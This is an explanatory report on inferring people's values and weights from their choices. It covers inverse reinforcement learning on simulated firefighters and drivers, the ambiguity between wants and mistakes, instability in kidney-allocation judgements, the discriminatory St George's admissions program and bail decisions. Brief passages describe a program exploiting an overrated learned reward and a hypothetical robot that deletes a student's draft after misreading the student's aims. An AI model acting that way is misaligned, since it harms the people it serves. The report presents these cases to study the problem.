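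The program first learned the value scores from comparisons between *trajectories*, which are sequences of states and actions. Each comparison was a number between 0 and 1 for how much better one trajectory served a value, with 0.5 for a tie. Knowing only which trajectory was more professional would give the order of the scores but not the distances between them, which matter once the scores are multiplied by weights. The program adjusted a neural network until its scores reproduced the numbers in the comparisons.

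For each value, it had 10,000 comparisons from the fire and 7,000 from the roads. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues then combined the learned scores using various weights and checked whether the results ranked 1,000 random pairs of trajectories correctly. On the roads, the rankings were always right, because the scores are simple sums of road features. In the fire, where the scoring rules have many conditions, they were right at least 98.7% of the time.

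Real experts couldn't supply thousands of exact numbers, so Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suggest asking them to rate trajectories on a scale. They also prove that far fewer comparisons can suffice if the scores are simple sums. For example, with three road features, four well-chosen routes would be enough.

Given the scores, the program used inverse reinforcement learning to estimate the weights. For six firefighters with different weights, every estimate was within 0.002 of the true value.

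Much of that precision comes from the set-up. The firefighters were simulated, and they chose with exactly the kind of randomness that the method assumes. The program also received their true policies instead of a sample of their behaviour, and calculated from these how often they would take each action in each state. This is like having an endless record of their behaviour, so the results don't include the sampling error of a real one. The drivers were simulated too, and the program again received their true policies.

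### When two values go together

For the ten simulated drivers, the program found weights that reproduced their routes exactly, apart from ties. However, some of the weights were wrong. These are four of the ten, with weights in the order sustainability, comfort, efficiency:

| True weights | Recovered weights | Random pairs of routes ranked correctly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0, 0.33, 0.67 | 0.148, 0.405, 0.447 | 95.0% |
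| 0, 0.67, 0.33 | 0.127, 0.695, 0.178 | 98.3% |
| 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 0.541, 0.318, 0.141 | 97.8% |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0.009, 0.982, 0.009 | 99.8% |

The first driver doesn't care about sustainability, but seems to give it about 15% of the total weight. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues explain that this happens because roads that save time also tend to save fuel. If time and fuel use always rose and fell in a fixed proportion, moving weight from one to the other wouldn't change how the routes rank, so even an unlimited number of observed trips couldn't show how the driver weighs each one.

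Correlation probably explains only part of the error, since the first driver's comfort weight is also too high. The drivers always took the best route, so their behaviour never showed how close the second-best one was. A range of weights therefore fits their behaviour equally well, as with the perfectly consistent person earlier. The firefighters sometimes departed from their best action, which helped to narrow the range of weights that fit their behaviour.

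The errors hardly matter on these roads, because the predicted trips have almost the same average fuel use, comfort and travel time as the real ones. They would matter if saving fuel meant a longer trip. For example, the model might recommend a slower route that uses less fuel, which the first driver wouldn't want.

### Grouping people by their weights

The hierarchical method pools people into groups that the researchers choose, such as countries. In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026) instead had a program group people with similar weights.

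Each person compares pairs of trajectories and says which one they prefer overall and which one better serves each value. They can also call the two equal. The program then alternates between assigning each person to the group whose weights best predict their answers and adjusting the groups' weights and a shared set of value scores to fit those answers better. It also trains a policy for each group and, as the policies develop, asks people to compare trajectories that these policies produce.

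Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues use comparisons because observed behaviour may show only what people like best. If someone always picks a over b and c, we don't learn which of b and c they prefer. A reward learned from such a record can rank the best action correctly and still misrank the others, which becomes a problem when the best one isn't available. However, comparisons are hypothetical questions, and people's answers may differ from what they would actually do.

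The tests again used simulated people. The 15 firefighters had five different sets of weights between them. The 28 drivers, who weighed reaching their destination, pedestrian safety and comfort, had 14. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues compared the new method with an earlier version that groups people without using further questions, and with an existing algorithm that uses further questions but doesn't group people.

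| Method | Firefighters' preferences predicted | Drivers' preferences predicted | Largest shortfall of firefighter policies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grouping only | 91.5% | 77.1% | 46.7 |
| Further questions only | 92.2% | 89.0% | 1.2 |
| Both | 96.8% | 90.8% | 0.2 |

The first two columns give accuracy on comparisons not used in the fitting. The last column shows how many points of weighted score the learned policies fell short of the best possible ones. Good policies earn roughly 4 to 7 points on each value, so a shortfall of 46.7 is very large.

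The reward that produced this result predicted 91.5% of the firefighters' preferences. A program that maximises a learned reward favours the situations that the reward rates highest, which may be ones that it overrates and that the comparisons barely covered. Asking people about what the policies actually do exposes such errors. Accuracy in predicting recorded preferences is therefore weak evidence that a program can safely act on the learned reward, even in the same simulated building.

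The new method usually sorted the firefighters into four groups rather than five, and the drivers into four to six. Some groups had different weights but the same policy. Only 47% of the firefighter groups' policies were among the best possible, meaning that no other policy did better on one value without doing worse on the other, though most of the rest were close. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues want to reduce the number of questions before trying the method on real people.

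### Why behaviour fits many rewards

The drivers' weights illustrate the general problem that many different rewards explain the same behaviour, which Ng and Russell noticed in the first paper on inverse reinforcement learning. For example, a reward of 0 for everything explains any behaviour, because it makes every action equally good.

Part of this ambiguity is harmless. If someone always takes the best action, doubling every reward doesn't change what they do or what would serve them. According to a result by Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh, an observer can remove other ambiguity by watching the same person act in enough different environments, as long as the person always acts optimally.

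People don't always act optimally, and Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that this creates a worse ambiguity. They split a person into a reward R, which is what the person wants, and a *planner* p, which turns wants into behaviour. The planner includes the person's skill, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the result, the policy π:

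p(R) = π

For any reward and any behaviour, some planner connects the two. The proof takes one line, because a planner can simply ignore the reward and produce that behaviour regardless. Suppose a doctor comforts every patient. Apart from the obvious explanation, at least three others fit perfectly:

- She wants nothing, and comforts patients out of pure habit.
- She gets a reward of 1 for whatever she in fact does and 0 for anything else, and always takes the higher reward.
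- She gets a reward of −1 for whatever she in fact does and 0 for anything else, and always takes the lower one.

A helpful program would act very differently under each explanation. Under the first, nothing it did would matter to her. Under the second, it should copy her, mistakes included. Under the third, it should do anything except what she does. Watching her for longer wouldn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows what she would do in every situation.

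A poker game gives a less artificial example. Alice has a very strong hand, and Bob is betting confidently. She calls, which ends the round and settles who gets the money. She may want the money and have worked out that Bob probably can't beat her cards. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he will. Her call is consistent with both rewards, even though they are exact opposites.

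In practice, we would watch what Alice does when she knows Bob's cards. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that this would still rely on assumptions about how people's wants and beliefs produce their actions.

### Whether the simplest explanation is the right one

Scientists often choose the simplest of several theories that fit equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A program for the doctor's behaviour needs only a few more lines to produce any of the three strange explanations, so all three are close to the simplest possible. Simplicity also can't reliably be used to distinguish a sensible explanation from its mirror image, in which the person wants the exact opposite and plans exactly backwards, because producing the mirror image takes little more than two minus signs.

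They also argue that the sensible explanation is more complicated than the strange ones. It has to specify the size of every human bias and explain, for example, why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine. It also depends on judgements about what counts as rational, which vary between cultures and can change when someone hears a good argument.

This part is a conjecture, weaker than the rest. Any program that reproduces everything a person does will be long. If the brain contains something like goals and a flawed way of pursuing them, the shortest such program may contain them too. The strange explanations would then be slightly longer, because they add to that program. Similarly, in physics, "there are no laws, and these are simply the events that occur" fits all the evidence, but physicists still do well by preferring simple laws.

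This objection doesn't apply to the mirror image, which doesn't depend on the sensible explanation being complicated. The shortest program might also have no part that we could label "what she wants". *Preferences as an instinctive stance* holds that we attribute preferences to people to find out what would satisfy them, not to predict them better. If so, we can't use successful prediction to check whether we have attributed the right preferences.

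Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that learning what people want requires *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about people's wants or planning that can't be learned from observation alone. They don't consider the task hopeless, because people constantly judge each other's wants and mistakes and often agree, so they must already share such assumptions.

The methods in this report make strong assumptions. They model the planner as a softmax with positive sharpness, which favours better options, and they require weights between 0 and 1, which rules out a doctor who wants her patients to suffer. Together with value scores from a separate source, these assumptions exclude all the strange explanations above. They are reasonable for most people, but they imply that every regular pattern in behaviour is evidence of what a person values.

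### Assuming or learning how people err

One remedy is to build a known human error into the planner. Owain Evans and colleagues, for example, wrote programs that estimate preferences together with specific biases, such as valuing immediate rewards too highly. This works if the person really has the bias built into the planner.

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, give an example of what can happen when a program assumes the wrong bias. A student starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline after a run of late nights. The student underestimated the work, but a program that assumes the student overvalues immediate rewards may infer that the student enjoys writing at night. A robot trying to help might then delete the draft so that the student can enjoy writing it again.

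Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner from data instead. They assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar tasks. That alone doesn't rule out the mirror image, so they tried two further assumptions. One was that the person is close to optimal, and the other was that the observer already knows what the person wants in some of the tasks. Under the second assumption, a neural network learns how the person plans from those tasks. The program then holds the network fixed while it searches for the rewards that explain the other tasks. For the doctor, this would mean watching her in situations where her aim isn't in doubt, seeing how she falls short of it, and allowing for the same failings elsewhere.

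They tested this on simulated people who moved around a grid with good and bad locations. Some were overconfident, some looked only a few steps ahead, and some gave in to small rewards on the way to large ones. Others knew they were prone to giving in, so they took a longer, more dangerous path to avoid temptation. An observer could easily mistake that choice for a love of danger.

Learning the planner could work better than assuming the wrong bias. But the neural network planned less exactly than a conventional algorithm, which reduced accuracy much more than learning the biases improved it. An exact planner with slightly wrong assumptions therefore did better overall. Shah and colleagues expected their method to improve with better planning networks, so the 2019 result isn't conclusive. In the meantime, they recommended combining data with what psychologists already know about human biases.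 Records of how decisions turned out can also help separate mistakes from values.

An error can even be useful if the observer understands it. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of a person near a hole, with rewards in two directions. A rational person moves away from the hole regardless of which reward is larger, so the observer doesn't learn which one they prefer. An optimist risks the hole to reach the larger reward. An observer who knows about the optimism learns which reward the person wants, but one who assumes the person is rational may conclude that they don't mind falling in.

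## Handling people who decide inconsistently

Choice models treat a person's departures from their usual choice as random, and the choice sharpness measures how rare they are. But people may also choose differently because they are tired, the question was worded differently, or they have changed their minds. In several of the most detailed studies of such inconsistency, people choose which of two patients should get a kidney.

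### Weights for a kidney exchange

Someone who needs a kidney may have a relative who is willing to donate but medically incompatible. A kidney exchange lets such pairs swap donors. An algorithm looks for the set of swaps that gives the most patients a transplant, and several sets may tie. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) used people's choices to break these ties.

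Freedman and colleagues first asked 100 people which facts about patients an allocation policy should consider. The most common answers were age, health-related behaviour and general health. They turned these into three contrasts: age 30 versus 70, one alcoholic drink a month versus five a day before diagnosis, and no other major health problems versus skin cancer in remission. This gives eight kinds of patient and 28 possible pairs. Another 289 people judged all 28 pairs, and a two-option choice model gave each kind of patient a score.

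The young, healthy patient who rarely drank scored 1, and the same patient with skin cancer in remission scored 0.24. In this version of the model, the probability of choosing a patient is that patient's score divided by the sum of both patients' scores, so people would choose the healthy patient 1 / 1.24, or about 81%, of the time. This doesn't mean that they consider saving the healthy patient four times as important. For this reason, and because nobody had compared different numbers of patients, Freedman and colleagues didn't let the weights reduce the number of transplants.

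In simulations, about 62% of patients found a match with or without the weights. With the weights, the highest-ranked patients found one nearly twice as often as the lowest-ranked. Almost all of the effect was on pairs whose blood types make them hard to match. The results hardly changed when the researchers used evenly spaced weights, from 1 down to 0.993, that kept the patients in the same order. So errors in the weights matter here mainly if they change the ranking. Freedman and colleagues present the work as a proof of concept and advise against using these weights in a real exchange.

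Each person judged each pair only once, so we don't know whether they would have given the same answers the next day. Random changes would largely cancel out across 289 people, but software that acts for a single person can't average over many people's answers. Averaging also wouldn't remove an influence that pushed everyone in the same direction, such as the wording of the question.

### How often people change their answers

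*Response instability* means that a person gives different answers to the same question at different times. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) measured it in two surveys that recruited 30 and 82 people. Participants could complete up to ten sessions over two weeks, with 60 pairs of patients in each. Six pairs appeared in every session, disguised by shuffling the patients' positions and the order of the facts. The results cover the 19 and 52 people who gave at least 300 answers.

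Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a larger study with up to five sessions, in which six pairs appeared twice per session. They analysed the 404 people who completed at least three sessions. Both teams calculated *response stability* for each person and pair:

response stability = times the person chose their more frequent answer / times they saw the pair

Keswani and colleagues' verbal definition describes the opposite fraction, but they use this formula. Someone who picks the same patient in 8 out of 10 showings has a stability of 80%. The lowest possible value is 50%, and with few showings the measure makes people look more stable than they are. For example, someone who chose by coin toss would average 66% stability over six showings, because six tosses usually don't split evenly.

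People in the larger study changed their answers 6–20% of the time on average, depending on the pair. In Boerstler and colleagues' second survey, stability averaged at least 99% on three easy pairs, where almost everyone chose the same patient, and 86–88% on three hard pairs. Only 5 of the 52 people were perfectly stable on all six.

In one hard pair, patient A would gain 10 years of life, could work 20 hours a week after the transplant, has an elderly dependent, has waited five years and is underweight. Patient B would gain 20 years, could work 40 hours a week, has no dependents, has waited three years and is obese. About 53% of answers favoured patient A.

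Carelessness explains little of the instability in this survey. Someone who picked at random 10% of the time would depart from their usual answer about 5% of the time, even on easy pairs, but participants did so on those pairs 1% of the time or less. They also took longer when they departed from their usual answer. For the pair above, those answers took an average of 13.7 seconds, compared with 9.1 seconds for their usual answers. However, Boerstler and colleagues excluded sessions in which people failed attention checks, so careless answers may be more common in other surveys.

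People were more stable when the gap between the patients' weighted scores was larger, with a correlation of 0.43 on the hard pairs. The number of differences between the patients doesn't seem to explain the instability, since one of the easy pairs differed on all five facts, like the hard ones. Keswani and colleagues also found less stability on close decisions, and among people whose choices depended on more features.

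The softmax also predicts that people change their answers more often when the options are nearly tied. But Boerstler and colleagues point out that these close decisions are the most informative, so researchers who avoided them to get stable answers would learn much less about the weights.

### The limit on accuracy

Suppose a person departs from their usual answer to a question 10% of the time, independently on each occasion. Their answers on two occasions agree if both are the usual answer or both depart from it, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. A fixed rule makes the same prediction every time, so it can be right at most 90% of the time, by predicting the usual answer.

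| Departures from the usual answer | Two sittings agree | Highest possible accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 90.5% | 95% |
| 10% | 82% | 90% |
| 20% | 68% | 80% |

A model's accuracy should therefore be compared with this ceiling rather than with 100%. For the person who departs from their usual answer 10% of the time, a model that matches 85% of individual answers predicts the usual answer in roughly 94% of cases, because 0.9 × 0.94 + 0.1 × 0.06 is about 0.85.

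The highest accuracy a model can reach depends on the mix of questions. Suppose 70% of the pairs in a survey were easy and 30% were hard, and people departed from their usual choice 1% of the time on easy pairs and 14% of the time on hard ones. The ceiling would then be about 95%. Sheraz, Skorburg and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning*, fitted a separate model to each person's kidney choices and reached average accuracies of 89–92%. A few repeated pairs aren't enough to tell how close that is to the ceiling, because the ceiling may be different for the pairs that people saw only once.

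Sheraz and colleagues also gave a model of the whole group a measure of how stable each participant's answers were. This raised or lowered the model's accuracy by less than one percentage point. One likely reason is that how often someone changes their answers doesn't predict which patient they will choose next.

### Whether the weights drift

A model of a person will get worse with time if the person's weights change, but not if the weights are fixed and only the answers are noisy. Both teams looked for changes in weights by fitting a separate model to each of a person's sessions and comparing the models' predictions.

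In Boerstler and colleagues' second survey, models from two sessions of the same person agreed on about 80% of all possible pairs, and models of different people agreed on 73%. People therefore seemed to agree with themselves only slightly more than with strangers. But 60 answers are too few to determine a model precisely. When Boerstler and colleagues simulated participants who always followed a strict list of priorities, models from different sessions still agreed on only 89%.

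They take the difference between 80% and 89% as evidence that people change how they decide. Random answers could also produce this difference, because they would make the fitted models differ even if a person's weights never changed. A fairer test would compare the real participants with simulated people who have fixed weights but change their answers equally often.

The larger study has better evidence of drift. Keswani and colleagues measured *model stability*, which corrects the agreement between two models for chance:

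model stability = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two models agree on 80% of pairs and would agree on 50% by chance, their stability is 0.6. Models from sessions further apart in time were less alike, which noise alone wouldn't cause, though the correlation was weak (−0.12). People who completed all five sessions took only about eight days on average, so the study can't show how much weights change over months or years.

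Keswani and colleagues then divided people at the median on both kinds of stability. They found 147 people with stable answers and stable models, and 153 with neither. Models trained on each person's own answers had an error rate that was on average 16 percentage points higher for the unstable group than for the stable group. The gap was 5 points for a language model trained on everyone's answers, though that model made more errors than the individual models in every group.

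The accuracy ceiling explains some of this gap, because nobody can predict erratic answers as well as steady ones. Drift seems to add to the gap, since the unstable group's error rate rose with the time since training in three of four tests. It rose by only a few percentage points, so most of the gap probably comes from answers that were hard to predict from the start.

### How people explain their decisions

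Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 members of the American public as they made kidney allocation decisions. In a version of the hard pair above, 12 people chose patient A. Participants' methods varied more than this count shows. One person was torn and decided by the years of life gained. Another thought the advantages cancelled out and chose whoever had waited longer. Others gave each patient points for every advantage.

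Half of the participants used thresholds or similar adjustments. Several thought waiting time mattered only once it reached about five years, because the interviewers had told them that patients on dialysis live 5–10 years on average. Others ignored small differences. For example, one person ignored a two-year difference in waiting time and decided by the years of life gained.

A person can follow a rule that a weighted sum can't reproduce, even if they never change an answer. For example, they might always favour the patient who has waited longer, unless the waits differ by two years or less, in which case they favour the patient who would gain more years of life.

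| Patient | Years waited | Years of life gained |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ines | 7 | 10 |
| Jonas | 5 | 11 |
| Karim | 3 | 12 |

This person prefers Jonas to Ines, Karim to Jonas, and Ines to Karim. As with the tallying rule described earlier, no set of weights reproduces all three choices. An observer who fitted a weighted sum might blame the mismatch on noise, even though the person would make the same choices if asked again.

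A feature's importance could also depend on the rest of the comparison. One participant gave more weight to waiting time when the patients were similar in other ways. A linear model, which gives each feature a single weight, can't represent this. Most participants said that assigning weights to features described their approach well, but when asked for the weights, they could only say which features counted for more.

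These interviews are good evidence that linear models misdescribe the way many people decide, but weaker evidence that the models predict badly. Many thresholds depend on a patient's actual figures, such as whether they have waited five years, and not just on the difference between patients. Yet when Boerstler and colleagues added the actual figures to their linear model, it didn't fit people's choices any better. People's explanations may also be partly after-the-fact justifications.

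During the interview, four of the 20 people changed their minds about whether a feature mattered. One had said that the hours a patient could work shouldn't count, but then realised that they might indicate quality of life. Six were unsure of some decisions, and several people wanted more information. Keswani and colleagues note that missing information can cause inconsistency. Someone might imagine a patient's dependents as small children one day and teenagers the next, and answer differently even though their values haven't changed.

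### Telling the causes apart

Changed answers, or answers that no fixed weights can explain, have several possible causes, and each calls for a different response.

| Cause | Pattern that would reveal it | What to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Noise | Answers to close decisions go back and forth without a trend | Average over all the answers |
| Fatigue | Changes are more common late in a session and less common after a break | Discard the late answers or give them less weight |
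| Simplified rules | Repeated pairs get the same answer, but a weighted sum keeps failing on certain kinds of pairs | Ask for reasons and fit the rule itself |
| Framing effects | Answers depend on the wording, the layout or the permitted responses | Vary these, average over the versions, and ask which answer the person stands by |
| Preferences formed during the task | Answers vary at first and then settle | Give recent answers more weight |
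| A change of mind | Answers switch once, stay switched, and change on related questions too | Ask for reasons, and use the new answers if the person stands by them |

Response stability can't distinguish these causes, because it doesn't depend on the order of the answers. Someone who alternates between two patients over ten answers has a stability of 50%. So does someone who picks one patient five times and then the other five times, but this person has probably changed their mind. If five answers of each kind came in random order, they would form two blocks less than 1% of the time (2 of 252 possible orders).

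When a person's answers to the same question vary because of noise, the choice model should use all of them, not just the majority answer, because occasional departures from the majority help to show how close the decision was. But the model can't correct for fatigue or framing if they push the answers in a consistent direction.

Fatigue can look much like forming a preference. In the larger study, Keswani and colleagues found that people with stable answers relied on fewer features as the sessions went on, perhaps to save effort or perhaps because they had worked out what mattered to them. The sessions were about two days apart, so ordinary tiredness should have worn off in between. If people went back to using more features at the start of each session, that would suggest fatigue. If they didn't, they might have settled on a view or become bored with the survey, and we couldn't tell which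 from their choices alone.

People whose answers and models were both unstable kept using many features but changed how much each one counted. Keswani and colleagues suggest that these people may not have formed their preferences yet, may have judged each case separately, or may have answered more randomly. They took less time than people with unstable answers but stable models, so some may not have thought very hard. Giving their latest answers more weight would help if they were still forming a view, but would only add noise if they were answering at random.

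*Indecision Modeling* (McElfresh, Chan and colleagues, 2020) demonstrated a framing effect by changing the permitted responses. Two groups made the same 15 decisions about which of two patients should get a kidney. In the group of 60 people who had to choose a patient, 83% of answers favoured the more popular one. The other group, of 62, could also flip a coin, and did so about 30% of the time. Of their remaining answers, 89% favoured the more popular patient. Counting each coin flip as half a vote for each patient gives 77% instead, and neither figure matches the 83% from the forced choices.

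In one comparison, two patients who needed a kidney differed only in that one had three drinks a week and the other had four. People who had to choose overwhelmingly favoured the lighter drinker, but most of those who could flip a coin did so. A survey without the coin flip would wrongly suggest that people want a difference of one drink a week to decide who gets the kidney.

Flanigan and Si's simulations treated indecision mainly as a sign that the considerations were nearly balanced. McElfresh and colleagues found that this described some people, while others were more likely to flip a coin when both patients were strong candidates. Reassuringly, the fitted weights were similar whether or not people could flip a coin, and both groups favoured patients who were younger, drank less and had more dependents.

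Asking for reasons can help, but people don't always describe their own choices accurately. Keswani and colleagues asked those who finished all five sessions how much each feature had influenced them. These ratings differed most from the weights fitted to their choices among people with the most stable answers, though the difference between groups was only borderline significant. The likely explanation is that these people relied on few features but reported being influenced by more. Still, reasons are more useful for explaining why someone's choices changed than as a substitute for the choices as evidence.

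Most of these patterns show up only if researchers repeat questions and record when people answered them. Repeating questions leaves less time for new ones. Boerstler and colleagues think a single session is enough if the choices are clear or if 80–90% stability is acceptable. For hard decisions with serious consequences, such as who gets a kidney, they recommend asking again on different days.

### Which answer should count

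Suppose someone gives the kidney to a patient with a dependent. Given the same choice a week later, they pick the other patient, who would gain more years of life, and say they have thought about it more. Should the new answer replace the old one?

The case for replacing a person's earlier decision with their later one is that reflection can bring up considerations they had missed. The interviewee who reconsidered working hours already cared about quality of life, but then noticed that the hours might be evidence of it. Averaging the old and new weights would be a poor compromise here. If someone's weight on dependents has really fallen from 0.8 to 0.2, they may never have held a view that matches a weight of 0.5.

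The case against favoring later answers is that they aren't always more considered. By the fifth session, a person may be basing their decisions on one fact and ignoring the other seven. Discussion can also lead people to adopt an interviewer's view, or to think of a clever reason for something they would reject the next day. And if the latest answer always takes precedence, the current one will lose its authority as soon as the person changes their mind again.

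Keswani and colleagues argue that software should follow legitimate changes in a person's decisions, such as those that come from reflection, and ignore changes caused by things like fatigue. They don't think choices alone can reliably show which kind of change has occurred. A person's most common answer doesn't automatically deserve priority either, since someone can be consistently prejudiced.

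When a person answers the same question inconsistently, the most reasonable approach is to show them both answers and ask which one they stand by, and why. If they name a consideration they had overlooked, it probably affects their earlier answers to similar questions too, so researchers should ask those questions again. If they imagined different facts about the patient each time, the question needs more detail, and the weight they give each value may not have changed. If they can't choose between the answers, the model should treat the decision as unresolved.

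This approach has its own bias, because people who see that they have contradicted themselves may invent a reason so that they look consistent. Researchers can partly check for this by asking the question again some days later in a different layout. If the person's reason still leads to the same answer, it is more likely to be one they really hold.

Some people will stand by both answers because they don't mind which patient gets the kidney, but Boerstler and colleagues point out that the choice still matters to the patients. If the decision-maker has no preference, a coin toss gives both patients an equal chance, whereas using the most recent answer could make the outcome depend on a passing mood.

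## Separating values from mistakes and prejudice

A person who acts on a false belief or a prejudice can still give the same answer every time, so repeating the question will reveal random inconsistency but not these errors. A model fitted to the person's choices will include these errors in its estimate of the person's values, and the better the model fits, the more closely it will reproduce them.

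### The admissions program at St George's

In the 1980s, about 2,000 people a year applied to St George's Hospital Medical School in London, which had 150 places. Staff interviewed roughly a quarter of the applicants and rejected the rest on the basis of their application forms. Geoffrey Franglen, a member of staff, wrote a program to reduce this work. According to *A Blot on the Profession* (1988), an editorial in the British Medical Journal, the school also hoped the program would make selection more consistent.

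Franglen analysed how the selectors made their choices and adjusted the program until, by 1979, its gradings had a 90–95% correlation with theirs. By 1982, the program did all the initial selection. It gave women and people from racial minorities a lower chance of an interview than equally qualified white men, because the selectors had done the same. The application form didn't ask about race, so the program used surname and place of birth instead. The school may have refused interviews to as many as 60 applicants a year purely because of their sex or race.

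Joe Collier, a senior lecturer at the school, describes how this came out in *A racist episode a necessary reminder* (2020). A senior committee had reviewed the program before the school adopted it and had seen nothing wrong. In 1984 William Evans, a junior administrator, warned that it was discriminatory, and his manager told him to keep this confidential. In November 1986 Collier happened to pass Evans's office while Evans was processing applications. He asked Evans to change one applicant's sex and ethnicity on the screen and nothing else.

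The same applicant scored 19 as a white man, which was good enough for an interview, and 37 as a woman who wasn't white, which meant rejection. Evans said that the program penalised race much more heavily than sex. Franglen then came in, and when Collier told him that the program was illegal, he replied that it used to be worse.

Collier and his colleague Aggrey Burke reported the school to the Commission for Racial Equality, the public body that enforced the Race Relations Act. The Commission found the school guilty of racial and sexual discrimination in its admissions, but decided not to serve a formal notice. Its report came out on 25 February 1988. Four days later, a minister confirmed in a written answer that the school had accepted the finding and revised its procedures (Hansard, *St. George's Medical School*, 1988). The school also offered places to three people it had rejected.

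A fairer program would have looked less accurate. If a corrected program had interviewed those 60 applicants in place of 60 others, it would have changed 120 of the 2,000 decisions (6%), and most of the changes would have counted as errors when compared with the selectors' choices. Someone choosing between the two programs by their agreement with past decisions would have picked the discriminatory one. But the loss of accuracy would have been small, so we can infer very little from high agreement about whether a program is fair.

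The program made the prejudice easier to prove. Collier could change the entries for an applicant's race and sex and see how much the score changed. He couldn't have asked the selection panel to judge the same applicant twice, as a white man and as a woman from a minority, without the panel noticing. Researchers who estimate ethical weights can run the same check on any model that uses race or sex directly.

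### When a false belief looks like a value

The selectors may have disliked minority applicants, or they may have wrongly believed that such applicants would make worse doctors. Dislike and mistaken belief can lead to the same recorded decisions, but they call for different corrections.

Bail decisions show this more exactly. A bail judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. Suppose a judge gives safety the weight w and the defendant's liberty the weight 1 − w, and detains the defendant when

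w × risk > 1 − w

Here, risk is the probability that the defendant will miss a court date or commit a crime if released. If the judge is undecided about defendants whose risk she believes to be 0.4, then 0.4w = 1 − w, so w = 1 / 1.4, or 0.71. Suppose their true risk is only 0.2. An analyst who uses the true figure and assumes the judge knows it will instead solve 0.2w = 1 − w and get 1 / 1.2, or 0.83.

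| Risk used in the calculation | Weight on safety | Weight on liberty | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4, which the judge believes | 0.71 | 0.29 | 2.5 |
| 0.2, which is true | 0.83 | 0.17 | 5 |

The analyst concludes that safety counts five times as much as liberty for this judge, when it counts two and a half times as much. Both sets of weights reproduce her past decisions about these defendants, as long as each is combined with the risk used to calculate it. They lead to different decisions once she has reliable information. If she learns that a new defendant's risk is 0.3, her real weights lead to release, because 0.71 × 0.3 is 0.21, which is less than liberty's weight of 0.29. Software with the analyst's weights would recommend jail, because 0.83 × 0.3 is 0.25, which is more than liberty's weight of 0.17.

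A false belief about one group can also look like a value that depends on context. Suppose the judge is right about the risk of white defendants but believes that Black defendants are twice as risky as they are. An analyst who estimates separate weights by race will find a safety weight of 0.71 for white defendants and 0.83 for Black defendants. Another judge might know the true risks but actually have those two weights, because they care less about the liberty of Black defendants, and would make identical decisions. This is an example of the general ambiguity between aims and errors, which more decisions of the same kind won't resolve.

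One way to tell the judges apart is to ask them to estimate each defendant's risk before deciding, and compare the estimates with what happens. But a prejudiced judge may give a high estimate to justify a detention she wants anyway. Showing her the correct figures and seeing whether her decisions change is more informative. If she starts releasing the defendants she used to detain, her false belief was probably the cause. If she accepts the figures and still detains them, the false belief can't have been the whole explanation.

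### Outcomes that nobody sees

The calculation above needs the true risk, which is hard to measure. A detained defendant can't miss a court date or commit a crime outside, so the records contain these outcomes only for people whom judges released. This is called the *selective labels problem*. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) explains that the data for judging a new system come from the decisions that the system is meant to improve.

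Detained defendants may not be like released ones with the same charge and criminal record. A judge may have detained someone because of something she saw in the courtroom. If she was right, a program trained on the released defendants would underestimate the risk of people like the one she detained.

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, got around this partly by using the almost random assignment of cases to judges, which should give each judge a similar mix of defendants. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, and a stricter one releases 80 of another 100. A program can choose ten more people to detain from the lenient judge's 90, all of whose outcomes are known. The researchers can then compare the crimes of the remaining 80 with those of the 80 whom the stricter judge released.

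In one simulation, an algorithm that ranked defendants by predicted risk reduced crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduced jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime.

The judges may have had aims that the algorithm ignored, so this doesn't by itself show that they made mistakes. For instance, a judge who worries mainly about violence might knowingly release someone who is likely to miss a court date. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore checked other outcomes, and found that every category of crime could fall while racial disparities also shrank. This answers the objection for violent crime and racial inequality, but not for aims that the data don't reflect, such as keeping a parent with their children.

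### A test for mistaken predictions

Rambachan's *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (2024) shows what a researcher has to assume before calling a judge's decisions mistaken. If any fact about a defendant may affect the judge's values, almost any record is consistent with accurate predictions, because the judge could apply different values to each kind of defendant. The same is true if the researcher assumes nothing about whether detained defendants would have missed court if released. The researcher therefore has to limit which facts may affect the judge's values and find an upper limit on how many detained defendants would have missed court.

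Lenient judges' decisions put an upper limit on how many of the defendants detained by stricter judges would have missed court. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants with short criminal records, and 15 of them miss court. Even if all 10 she detained would also have missed court, the total would be 25. A stricter judge releases 60 of 100 similar defendants, and 10 of them miss court, so at most 15 of the 40 the stricter judge detained, or 38%, would have missed court.

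Suppose this stricter judge also releases some defendants with long records, and half of them miss court. Under the rule above, releasing them makes sense only if her weight on safety is at most 0.67, and detaining the others makes sense only if it is at least 0.73. No single weight satisfies both conditions. She may have learned things in court that aren't in the data, but that can't explain the conflict, because the figures describe the people she released and detained after learning them. If we assume that a criminal record can affect her predictions but not her values, she must have misjudged the risks.

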